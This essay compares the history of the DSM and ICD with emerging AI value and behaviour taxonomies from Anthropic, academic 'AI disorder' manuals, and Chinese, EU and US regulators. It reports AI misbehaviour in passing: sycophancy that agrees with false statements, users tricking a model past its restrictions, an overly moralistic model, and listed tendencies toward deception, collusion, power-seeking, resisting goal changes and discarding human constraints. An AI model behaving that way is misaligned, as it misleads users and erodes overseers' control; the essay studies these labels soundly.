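# What disputes over psychiatric and disease classification predict for official taxonomies of AI values and behaviour

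## What the DSM and the ICD are, and how their history can support a prediction

The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) and the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) are the two standard lists of mental disorders. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the DSM, which covers only mental disorders. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the ICD, which covers all diseases, injuries and causes of death and has one chapter on mental disorders. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* (Dalal and Sivakumar, 2009) notes that researchers mostly use the DSM, while every country has to report basic illness figures to WHO in ICD categories. Both manuals began as tools for collecting statistics and now help decide practical matters such as whose treatment is paid for.

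Researchers and governments have begun to draw up similar lists for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These lists sort the values that a system expresses in its answers, or the ways it tends to behave, and a few already affect whether a company may sell a system. The older manuals have a long record of trouble, along with some successes. We can use that record to predict what will happen to the AI lists only if we know why each trouble or success occurred.

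### An entry in the DSM

The fifth edition of the DSM runs to 947 pages, according to the philosopher Rachel Cooper's encyclopedia article *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)*. Each disorder has a set of diagnostic criteria, which list the symptoms a patient must show, followed by some pages of text on matters such as how the condition usually develops and how it varies between cultures. The criteria commonly include a minimum duration, and they exclude cases in which another medical condition explains the symptoms. Many also require that the person suffers some harm, which excludes people who are merely odd.

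Major depression is a good specimen. Its entry has nine symptoms:

1. depressed mood
2. a marked loss of interest or pleasure
3. weight or appetite going up or down
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. slowed or agitated movement
6. tiredness
7. a sense of worthlessness or undue guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurring thoughts of death or suicide

The diagnosis requires at least five of the nine symptoms, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. None of the nine concerns a cause. Cooper calls this kind of rule polythetic, meaning that a large enough subset of the list is enough. Dalal and Sivakumar contrast it with the periodic table, where an element must meet an exact set of conditions to have its place.

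A polythetic rule can give very different people the same diagnosis. Two patients who each meet five of the nine criteria for depression must share at least one, but they may share only one, as the US National Academies' report *Ontologies in the Behavioral Sciences* (2022) notes. Even a shared criterion can cover opposite problems. Suppose one patient has depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another has lost interest in everything, sleeps twelve hours a day, feels worthless, cannot concentrate and keeps thinking about death. They share only the sleep criterion, which one meets by sleeping too little and the other by sleeping too much. The rule allows 227 combinations of the nine criteria. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (Fried and Nesse, 2015) splits the criteria into sub-symptoms and counts roughly 1,000.

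### What each manual was first for

The DSM grew out of hospital statistics. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *DSM History*, the 1840 US census recorded "idiocy/insanity" as a single item, and the 1880 census distinguished seven conditions, among them mania, melancholia and epilepsy. Dalal and Sivakumar write that by the turn of the century almost as many classifications were in use as there were mental hospitals, so nobody could compare patients across institutions. In 1917 the association, then under an older name, helped draw up a plan for uniform hospital statistics, which the Bureau of the Census adopted. A *Statistical Manual for the Use of Institutions for the Insane* followed in 1918. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) counts 21 disorders in the manual, 19 of them psychotic, as one would expect of a list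 for asylums.

Surís and colleagues add that American psychiatrists largely ignored this manual through its ten editions. Cooper writes that most US mental hospitals were using the tenth edition when work on the DSM began. Both may be right, since a hospital can report its statistics using categories that its doctors do not use when thinking about their patients.

During the Second World War, psychiatrists had to treat soldiers with acute reactions to stress, a kind of patient the asylum list barely covered. The army, the navy and the veterans' hospitals each ended up with its own classification system. The American Psychiatric Association published the first DSM in 1952 to replace these systems. It was a slim paperback of short descriptions, and clinicians chose the one that seemed to fit the patient best.

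The ICD began with causes of death. In the seventeenth century John Graunt used the London Bills of Mortality, the city's lists of deaths, to estimate what share of children died before the age of six. The bills gave no ages, so he took all the deaths under headings such as "teeth and worms" and "overlaid", added half of those under smallpox and a few other headings, and arrived at 36 per cent. Later evidence suggests that this was a good estimate, according to WHO's *History of the development of the ICD*. So a crude list can serve one purpose well. William Farr, the first medical statistician of the General Register Office of England and Wales, wanted uniform disease names, and compared their importance to that of "weights and measures in the physical sciences".

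The ICD descends directly from a list of causes of death that the International Statistical Institute adopted in 1893. Jacques Bertillon, the head of statistics for the city of Paris, had prepared the list with a committee, and its longest version had 161 titles. Delegates from 26 countries revised it in 1900 and agreed that it should be revised every ten years. Several attempts at a companion list of illnesses won little acceptance, because they added only a few subdivisions to the list of deaths. The sixth revision, in 1948, was the first to cover illness as well as death and the first to include a section on mental disorders. WHO took charge of the work with that revision.

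The DSM years in the table below are publication years. The ICD years from 1948 on are when each revision took effect, as given on WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* page.

| Year | DSM | ICD |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | | Bertillon's list of causes of death |
| 1900 | | First international revision |
| 1948 | | ICD-6, the first under WHO |
| 1952 | DSM-I | |
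| 1958 | | ICD-7 |
| 1968 | DSM-II | ICD-8 |
| 1979 | | ICD-9 |
| 1980 | DSM-III | |
| 1987 | DSM-III-R (revised) | |
| 1993 | | ICD-10 |
| 1994 | DSM-IV | |
| 2000 | DSM-IV-TR (text revision) | |
| 2013 | DSM-5 | |
| 2022 | DSM-5-TR (text revision) | ICD-11 |

The American Psychiatric Association is preparing a further DSM and published a plan for it in January 2026 (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). In the ICD, Bertillon's 161 causes of death had become 2,036 categories by the tenth revision, according to the *International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision* (1995), from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). ICD-11 has around 17,000 codes, according to PAHO's *WHO’s new International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) comes into effect* (2022), but a code is a finer unit than a category, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

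### The turn to explicit criteria in 1980

DSM-II still relied on general descriptions of disorders, and by the 1960s there was considerable evidence that these were not enough. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, wrote in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* (1989) that clinicians and researchers "consistently were unable to agree" on diagnoses. The most striking evidence came from a project comparing New York with London. Hospitals in the two cities reported very different proportions of schizophrenia and manic-depressive illness. To find out whether the patients really differed, the researchers used semi-structured interviews, had clinicians rate videotapes, and reviewed case records. According to Surís and colleagues, inconsistent diagnostic methods accounted for the large discrepancies, and many New York patients diagnosed with schizophrenia would have been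 diagnosed with manic-depressive illness in London.

The remedy came from a small group of psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, who published criteria for 15 disorders in 1972. The criteria stated which symptoms a patient had to have and, in many cases, which symptoms ruled the diagnosis out. Spitzer and two colleagues revised and extended them for research, and found that agreement between clinicians was considerably better than in earlier studies. DSM-III then applied the same format to nearly all of its more than 200 disorders. Many of these had been little researched, and Cooper describes how Spitzer and the committees decided by expert consensus whether a diagnosis should require, say, four symptoms or five. The new criteria also avoided assumptions about causes, in the hope that clinicians of every school could use them. Biologically minded psychiatrists liked this more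 than psychoanalysts did, because psychoanalysts regard surface symptoms as a poor guide to what is wrong with a patient.

Spitzer was the chief architect of the change, and his account attributes it entirely to disagreement between clinicians. Kawa and Giordano (2012), in *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, describe other pressures. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz had argued that psychiatric conditions were not all true illnesses. Federal research money was shrinking, and insurers were cutting back, partly because they thought psychiatry's loose categories led to wasteful spending. Psychologists and social workers offered similar talking therapies for much less. Precise criteria seemed likely to help with all of these problems, so it is hard to say whether the studies of disagreement would have been enough to bring about the change by themselves.

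### Taxonomy, reliability, validity, regulatory yardstick

A taxonomy is an ordered list of categories with rules for what belongs in each, such as a library's shelving scheme. Dalal and Sivakumar call such a list a classification and use "taxonomy" for the study of how to classify, but the everyday sense is more useful for comparing medicine with AI.

Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater twice, give the same label to the same case. If two psychiatrists watch one recorded interview and the first writes down schizophrenia while the second writes down manic-depressive illness, that is a failure of reliability. (Researchers often report agreement as kappa, a figure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.)

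Validity is the degree to which a label picks out something real that supports explanation and prediction. High reliability is little evidence of validity. If a hospital sorted its patients by the day of the week they were born, two clerks with the birth certificates would agree every time, but the label would not help a doctor choose a drug. Low reliability does limit validity, because if doctors cannot agree on who has a disorder, a study of "people with the disorder" is a study of a mixed group. Dalal and Sivakumar call reliability a ceiling for validity.

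A regulatory yardstick is a taxonomy whose labels trigger payment, permission, penalty or legal status. A birdwatcher's field guide is a taxonomy but not a yardstick, because its labels have no such consequences. The DSM becomes a yardstick when a diagnosis requires a school to give a child extra support, a use Cooper mentions. The same entry can serve only as a description in a research laboratory but become a yardstick when an insurer uses it to decide whether to pay.

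### How an argument from one classification to another works

The weak version of the argument runs like this: the DSM had trouble, a list of AI behaviours looks like the DSM, so the AI list will have trouble too. Nobody could test that. It leaves open which trouble to expect, and the resemblance may lie in features that had nothing to do with the trouble, such as having a committee and a thick book. A better argument goes through causes, in four steps:

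1. Name the mechanism that produced the result in medicine.
2. Name the conditions which that mechanism needs.
3. Check whether those conditions hold for the AI list.
4. State what observation would refute the prediction.

The later sections follow this method, for the manuals' successes as well as their failures. A short example shows how it goes.

DSM-III's developers expected research to refine their categories. In many cases it did not, and Cooper argues that this was because so many people had come to use the categories that changing them caused widespread disruption. DSM-5's planners talked of a "paradigm shift" and the revision cost about $25 million, but the result looked very much like DSM-IV. Disruption may not explain this case, since critics of a proposed regrouping said that it lacked evidence, and the old categories may have survived because nobody had better ones. The ICD is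 a clearer example of practical costs limiting change. The original plan for its ninth revision was to do little more than update it, mainly because every revision required costly changes to data-processing systems.

So a list becomes hard to change when changing it would burden the people who depend on it. That requires many separate users who have built records or decisions around the categories, and old labels that take a lot of work to translate into new ones. The first condition will hold for an AI list once developers, auditors and buyers write their tests and contracts around it. The second may well fail, because an engineer can put an old AI system through a new test if someone has kept the system, whereas nobody can go back and interview the patients of 1985 under new criteria. This supports a fairly narrow prediction that AI lists will become hard to change where contracts and laws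 refer to their categories, and much less so where users only want comparable test results. It would count against this prediction if a regulator replaced the main categories of a list already in force and its users moved over within a year or so without keeping the old list going alongside.

DSM-I was a variant of ICD-6, and the developers of DSM-IV and ICD-10 worked closely together. The two manuals are therefore not independent trials, and a problem that appears in both may have a single origin. It is more helpful to compare conditions within the ICD, such as tuberculosis, which doctors define by its cause, and migraine, which they define by its symptoms. If a difficulty comes from ignorance of causes, it should affect migraine but have little effect on tuberculosis. If it comes from the way insurers pay, it should affect both.

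## The lists of AI values and behaviours that exist, and which of them carry penalties

Researchers and governments have drawn up at least seven lists of AI values or behaviours since the start of 2025. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has catalogued the values that appear in Claude's answers. Academics have written three manuals of AI disorders in the style of the DSM or a doctor's case notes. China, the European Union and the United States each have an official list. Only the official lists are used to regulate companies so far. A company that falls short of one may fail to register its service, pay a fine or lose a government contract. The academics who wrote one of the manuals would like regulators to use it too.

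### Catalogues built from conversations

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied which values Claude expresses when ordinary people use it. They define a value as a normative consideration (one about what is good, right or worth having) that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. They judge this from the text of the answer and make no claim about the model's internals. For example, if a user complains that a new job does not match the role they applied for, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which would count as "personal agency", or using it to build new skills, which would count as "professional growth".

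The team built the catalogue in four steps:

1. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from about a week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 91 per cent of them.
2. A language model sorted the conversations by whether Claude's answers rested mainly on facts or needed a good deal of interpretation. The team kept the second kind, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44 per cent.
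3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went through these and named the values it found in Claude's side of each conversation. To protect privacy, the team dropped any label that came from only one or a few conversations. This left 3,307 distinct values.
4. The team turned each label into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm called k-means grouped the labels whose numbers lay close together. Grouping at coarser and coarser levels gave 266 clusters, then 26, then 5. People edited the names of the clusters by hand.

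The five top-level groups are practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal values. Practical and epistemic values account for more than half of the values Claude expressed, unsurprisingly, since people mostly use it for work. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9 per cent, while three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04 per cent of the time. The longer version of the paper by Huang and colleagues gives "filial piety" and "architectural clarity" as examples of these rare values. Two other rare labels, "dominance" and "amorality", helped the company's safety teams find conversations in which users had probably tricked Claude into ignoring its restrictions.

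The figure of 3,307 partly reflects how the labelling model words things. The catalogue has separate entries for "personal autonomy", "team autonomy", "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy", but another labeller might have used "autonomy" for all four. The five top-level groups also depend on the analyst's choice, since k-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests. Huang and colleagues found that "historical accuracy" came up disproportionately in discussions of controversial events and "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, so the same model would have produced a different tally if people had asked a different mix of questions that week.

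A list of this size is hard to use for comparing one model with another. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* offered something much smaller. The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, drawing equally on three newer models and the 20 most common languages, which gave roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. Claude marked every one of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. Finally, the researchers looked for values that tend to turn up together. Answers with the label "warm" often also have the label "encouraging" and less often "rigorous", so one can draw a line with warmth at one end and rigour at the other and place each conversation somewhere along it. They ended up with four such lines:

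- Deference or caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against possible harm.
- Warmth or rigour: encouraging the user, or concentrating on accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: putting uncertainty up front, or delivering a polished and confident answer.

This is a dimensional model, which describes a thing by its position on scales rather than its membership in categories. The four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation between conversations. If the 339 values occurred independently of one another, four axes would capture only a little over 1 per cent (4 out of 339). So there is a real pattern in the values, or at least in how the labelling model assigns them, but the axes miss 85 per cent of the variation, and an AI model's position on them is not a full account of its values.

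The differences between models are small but consistent with what users say about them. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Anthropic put Opus 4.7 at 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 at 0.14 towards deference. The gap of 0.38 is the widest between any two of the models on that axis. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two conversations picked at random would typically differ by more than a full standard deviation, so knowing which model was used does little to predict how any single conversation will go.

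Claude's behaviour also varied by language. It was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask for comments on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore get different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic does not yet know why this happens or how much of it is desirable. Official test results from English prompts may not carry over to other languages.

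Both studies are descriptive and carry no penalties for models with unusual scores. Anthropic has suggested running value profiles before and after each release to catch unexpected shifts, but the company would be checking its own products.

### Manuals in the style of the DSM

*Psychopathia Machinalis*, DSA-1 and M-CARE start from the other end. They list things that go wrong, and they borrow their form from medicine.

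*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) lists 32 dysfunctions under seven headings, from failures of knowledge to the corruption of a system's values. Its two authors began with failures researchers already recognised, such as "hallucination", where a model makes up plausible falsehoods. They then collected public reports of strange behaviour from laboratories, blogs and journalists, sorted these into themes, and matched the themes to human disorders. To be included, a dysfunction had to be persistent, impair the system significantly, and have a plausible cause specific to AI. Each entry gives diagnostic criteria, presumed causes, a human counterpart and suggested remedies. The authors stress that the psychiatric language is an analogy and that they are not attributing mental illness to machines.

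Some of the entries in *Psychopathia Machinalis* rename familiar faults. Hallucination becomes "Synthetic Confabulation", and a model too moralistic to be useful has "Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome". Other entries describe things that have not happened, such as "Übermenschal Ascendancy", in which an AI discards human constraints as obsolete. The paper describes its framework as partly speculative.

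They tested it on 12 professional colleagues, who read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose the best diagnosis for each from three options. On average, the raters agreed with the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time. Twelve people choosing at random would have agreed with it about 48 per cent of the time, because whichever option got the most votes counted as correct. The authors report a kappa of 0.70 for one pair of self-described experts, which is substantial agreement by the usual guidelines. These results are encouraging for a pilot, but picking from three options is much easier than picking from 32. Two of the incidents also look like ordinary software bugs, which the framework's own definition of a pathology excludes. One is a caching error that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and the other is the faulty trading code that cost the firm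 Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

*Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of Tokyo and Jawaharlal Nehru University, presents the first version of a "Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of AI Disorders" (DSA-1) as a counterpart to the DSM-5. Its nine chapters list 45 disorders, each with a code, criteria, suggested treatments and an outlook. A severity scale has four grades, based on how much harm comes to people. The researchers reviewed incident databases, papers and news reports, and grouped the failures by shared symptoms or causes.

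Mixing symptoms and causes in one list leads to overlapping categories. In Medicine for AI's *Full Classification Overview*, "Irrelevant Answer Disorder" names something a user would notice, while "Underfitting Syndrome" names a training problem in which a model fails to learn the patterns in its data. A badly trained model could easily have both, with the second causing the first. "Data-Poisoning Vulnerability Disorder" is a third kind of category, because it describes what an attacker could do to a system rather than anything the system has done.

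*Medicine for artificial intelligence* acknowledges that DSA-1 was written through several drafts with the help of language models, without a process for reaching expert consensus, and has not been tested for whether different people would assign the same diagnosis. It proposes that expert panels agree on criteria and then test them on shared cases. But it also calls on regulators to build screening for these disorders into their oversight, and suggests making diagnostic reports mandatory. It would be better to complete the tests before adopting either measure.

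*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) is mainly a standard form for case reports. It has 13 sections, including the model's identity and instructions, what prompted the investigation, other possible diagnoses and the model's own account of its behaviour. Jeong applies the form to 20 cases, of which eight come from AI agents in ordinary use, eight from laboratory experiments and four from published sources. He sorts the cases into five categories by mechanism, arguing that two models can produce the same falsehoods for different reasons. One may have learned errors from its training data, while another may have instructions that push it to answer even when it lacks the information. Retraining would suit the first model, and rewriting the instructions would suit the second.

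Jeong grades the evidence for each of the 20 cases on a four-level scale, and most are in the bottom two levels. Only one is based on a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. The experiment showed that strict instructions could override a model's normal tendency to cooperate. The effect ranged from 0.75 on his index in a game about trust to 0.10 in chess.

Jeong sorts by cause, whereas DSM-III left causes out. Engineers can investigate causes more easily than psychiatrists could, since they can change a model's instructions or training and watch what happens. But nobody has done this for most entries in these manuals, so many of the causes are still guesses.

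### China's 31 risks

China's official list is the only one of the three with a pass mark. The list appears in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese technology companies helped to draft the standard.

The appendix on risks has 31 entries in five groups:

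- Content that violates "socialist core values" (8 entries), from incitement to subvert state power to pornography and harmful false information.
- Discrimination (9 entries), for example by ethnicity, belief, region of origin or occupation.
- Commercial violations (5 entries), such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Violations of other people's rights (7 entries), such as defamation or a breach of privacy.
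- Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical information or counselling (2 entries): grossly inaccurate content, and content that is not grossly wrong but cannot help the user.

Every group except the last ends with a residual category, an "other" entry for cases that fit nowhere else.

The appendix has force because three clauses in the main text use it to define their terms, even though it is labelled "for Reference", which would normally mean that nobody has to follow it.

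Clause 4.1.1 forbids a provider to collect training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", which a note defines mainly as content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. Under clause 4.3.2, the rules for workers who label safety data should cover all 31 risks. Clause 5.2 requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output to be "qualified", meaning that it contains none of the 31 risks. A company therefore has to apply the whole appendix to tell whether it has met clause 5.2.

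The 31 categories are a requirement for what a model produces and a recommendation for how people label its training data. The 90 per cent rule uses "shall", while the rule for labelling workers uses "should", and the assessment guide treats full coverage in labelling as optional.

A second appendix, also "for Reference", explains how to run the test. The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, and the provider chooses how to distribute the remaining 870. It must update the bank every month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions and check the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 again and check those answers with keywords or a classifier. A sample of 1,000 may contain up to 100 failures. Every failure counts equally, whether the answer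 defames a stranger or incites separatism.

The easiest way to pass such a test would be to refuse every awkward question, so the standard adds two more question banks of at least 500 questions each. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5 per cent of a sample from the second. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so the model has to answer some political questions, and its answers have to be free of the 31 risks.

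A company that fails to meet the standard will probably have trouble getting or keeping a registration. The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory. But since August 2023 Chinese rules have required services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The standard is aimed at the same services, and its introduction lists supporting filing and registration among its purposes. It is harder to say how strictly officials apply it. In a note to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers and the speed at which they release new models.

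### The ten propensities in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's list concerns tendencies. It belongs to a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Appendix 1.3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names ten "model propensities", which it describes as inclinations or tendencies to show certain behaviours or patterns:

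1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values
3. a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as manipulation or deception
4. a tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure sources
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness
8. harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or power-seeking
9. collusion with other AI systems
10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems

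Lawlessness is defined as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to other people's legally protected interests. The glossary also defines deception. Most of the other entries are undefined phrases, some with an example. The only example given for "misalignment with human values" is "disregard for fundamental rights", so readers must work out for themselves much of what the phrase covers.

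Companies that have signed the Code must consider the ten propensities when they assess a model's risks, but the list sets no limit on any of them. The companies first compile the large-scale risks that the model might pose, and consider the propensities, as well as lists of capabilities and circumstances, as possible sources of these risks. They then test the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the model's propensities, among other things.

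Measures 4.1 and 4.2 govern the decision to release a model. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as a series of tiers, and may proceed only if the model meets them. If it does not, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and reduce the risk before trying again. The tiers must refer to capabilities, and the company "may additionally" include propensities. A developer could therefore describe all ten propensities in its report and still decide on release mainly by what the model can do. That makes this list a much weaker test of behaviour than China's, though a single bad finding could matter more because it could stop a release.

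The same report has to describe how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the topics it should refuse. Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that this is meant to let the AI Office judge whether a company's safety measures fit the risks. On this reading, a company has to document only the intended behaviours that could significantly affect a large-scale risk. For instance, a ban on helping people build chemical weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them.

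Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Chan notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, expects developers who have not signed to explain how they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code. The Code's categories therefore also affect companies that have not agreed to them. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows the Commission, from August 2026, to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaching the Act, and there are no set fines for individual propensities.

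### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in US contracts

The American list has only two entries. President Trump set them out in July 2025 in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the federal agencies for the White House, told the agencies how to apply them. The entries apply only to large language models that the government buys.

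OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04, defines truth-seeking as answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that models are nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

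OMB did not give agencies a test for either principle. It requires them to obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, user guides, and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more can ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters and any bias test results. It can also ask what the vendor has changed to comply with another government's rules. The official lists can therefore interact, because a developer that had adjusted a model to satisfy China's 31 categories or the EU Code might have to disclose this to an American customer.

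A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. OMB told agencies to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment so that they can terminate for default in such cases. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It is not binding for national security systems, but OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them.

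Agencies have since begun to turn the two principles into contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) took effect on 8 May and contains a clause for the department's AI contracts, except those under which contractors manage and operate its sites. The vendor must test for bias, for example with "prompt pairs" (matching questions posed from opposite political sides), and check compliance again every year. If the department finds a material failure, it gives the vendor time to correct it. After that it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future bids or end the contract. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the two principles in October 2026.

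The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, drafted a tougher clause in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), a summary on the law-firm blog Subject to Inquiry, the draft would let the government test a system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without revealing its methods. Failure could lead to suspension or termination. The privacy group EPIC and its coalition partners objected that nobody had defined "ideological neutrality", so officials would have wide discretion to decide who had violated it. This objection seems right about the draft. A vendor can prepare if it knows either the test methods or the standard it must meet, but when the methods are secret and the standard is vague, it can do little more than guess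 what the government wants.

These documents establish what the government may do to a vendor. They are not evidence of how often it has done so.

Two proposals from November 2026 would need official categories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", whose subjects would include human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Someone must decide which findings make training risky before a government can block it, and countries must agree on what counts as an incident before they can compare their reports.

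### Outputs, tendencies and intentions

The lists differ most in what they attach a label to.

| List | What a label describes | Possible cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's catalogue and axes | Values visible in conversations, then averaged | None |
| The three clinical-style manuals | A lasting fault, often with a presumed cause | None |
| China's standard | The content of single outputs | Trouble with registration |
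| EU Code of Practice | Tendencies of a model | No release until the risk is acceptable; fines under the AI Act |
| OMB's two principles | A model's answers and its developer's intentions | Loss of the contract |
| Energy Department's clause | Mainly a model's default behaviour | Withheld payment or loss of the contract |

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to praise ordinary remarks and agree with false statements. Jeong notes that people had no common vocabulary for this fault and described it as sycophancy, failed alignment, reward hacking and over-optimisation.

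*Psychopathia Machinalis* would classify the model's flattery as "Parasitic Hyperempathy", where a system puts a user's comfort ahead of accuracy, and DSA-1 would classify it as "Pathological Sycophancy Disorder". Anthropic's method has no separate entry for the fault, but would probably show the model shifting towards warmth and away from rigour. Most of the flattering answers would pass China's standard, because its 31 risks do not include excessive praise for a poor business plan. The EU Code would treat the flattery as a tendency, but it would affect the release only if it contributed to a large-scale risk such as the manipulation of many users. An American agency could call the flattery a breach of truth-seeking, but would have no grounds to end the contract under OMB's terms because OpenAI corrected the problem.

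Each kind of label also needs different evidence. Someone can judge an output by reading it and deciding whether it fits a category. Judging a tendency requires many outputs from varied situations, plus some reason to think the model behaves the same way outside the test. Anthropic's results on language show how easily the model's behaviour could differ there. An intention is a fact about people, so the evidence for it is in design documents, training instructions and emails.

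OMB's neutrality rule refers to all three, and this creates a gap between the memorandum and the contracts that implement it. Suppose a model leans towards one party because of the mix of text in its training data, though nobody at the company intended it. The developer has complied with the part of the rule that covers what is "intentionally" encoded. The same model would violate the Department of Energy's clause, which forbids a system from systematically favouring any party or viewpoint in its default behaviour, whether or not anyone meant it to.

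## How a descriptive list becomes a legal and financial test

The DSM and the ICD carried no penalties when they were tools for counting patients and deaths. Insurers, legislators and judges attached the penalties later, usually in five steps:

1. A professional body publishes a list for its own purposes.
2. An insurer, legislature or court has to sort people, and cites the list because writing its own would take years.
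3. Someone attaches a threshold, because the decision is yes or no.
4. People on either side of the threshold get different treatment, such as payment or no payment.
5. Pressure returns to the wording, since a word can now decide who gets the money or goes free.

The order can vary. With DSM-III, pressure from payers came before most of the thresholds.

### Payment

Some features of the early DSMs make sense only in a list made for counting. According to Surís and colleagues, DSM-I did not let clinicians give a patient more than one diagnosis, because its purpose was to produce population statistics. DSM-II lifted that ban. Kawa and Giordano note that it also had a heading for people who were "psychiatrically normal" but still warranted an examination. Statisticians need such a heading because everyone examined must be counted, but it means an insurer can't treat every entry in the list as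 an illness to pay for.

Insurers had been cutting back on psychiatry before DSM-III gave them criteria they could check. They could now ask which five symptoms of depression a patient had and for how long. The descriptions in DSM-II were too loose for such a question to be useful. The cutbacks are evidence that insurers wanted clearer categories, but not that they asked for any particular threshold.

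Hospital payment depends much more directly on the ICD. Since October 1983, Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has paid most hospitals a fixed sum for each stay. The sum depends on the patient's "diagnosis-related group", which software assigns largely from codes in the American version of the ICD. Researchers at Yale had devised these groups to help hospitals monitor their own care.

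Each group has a weight, and Medicare multiplies a base rate by that weight to set the hospital's payment. If the base rate is $6,000, a stay in a group with a weight of 1.0 earns the hospital $6,000. If a clerk adds a code for a serious complication and the stay moves to a group with a weight of 1.5, it earns $9,000. The same code would once have changed only a table of statistics. It now adds $3,000 to the payment, which tempts hospitals to upcode (to record a more serious diagnosis than the case warrants).

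### Benefits and schooling

Diagnoses also control access to public services. Texas has its own standards for deciding which school pupils have an intellectual disability. For young people in its criminal justice system, it requires the diagnosis to follow "the latest edition of the DSM", according to the US Supreme Court's *Moore v. Texas* (2017). This wording keeps the rule up to date, but it also lets the American Psychiatric Association, a private body, change how the rule works without a vote in Texas.

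The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, wrote its own rule for intellectual disorder. Claimants must show serious difficulty with everyday functioning and meet an IQ threshold. They meet the threshold with an overall score of 70 or below, or with 71 to 75 if they scored 70 or below on the verbal or performance part of the test.

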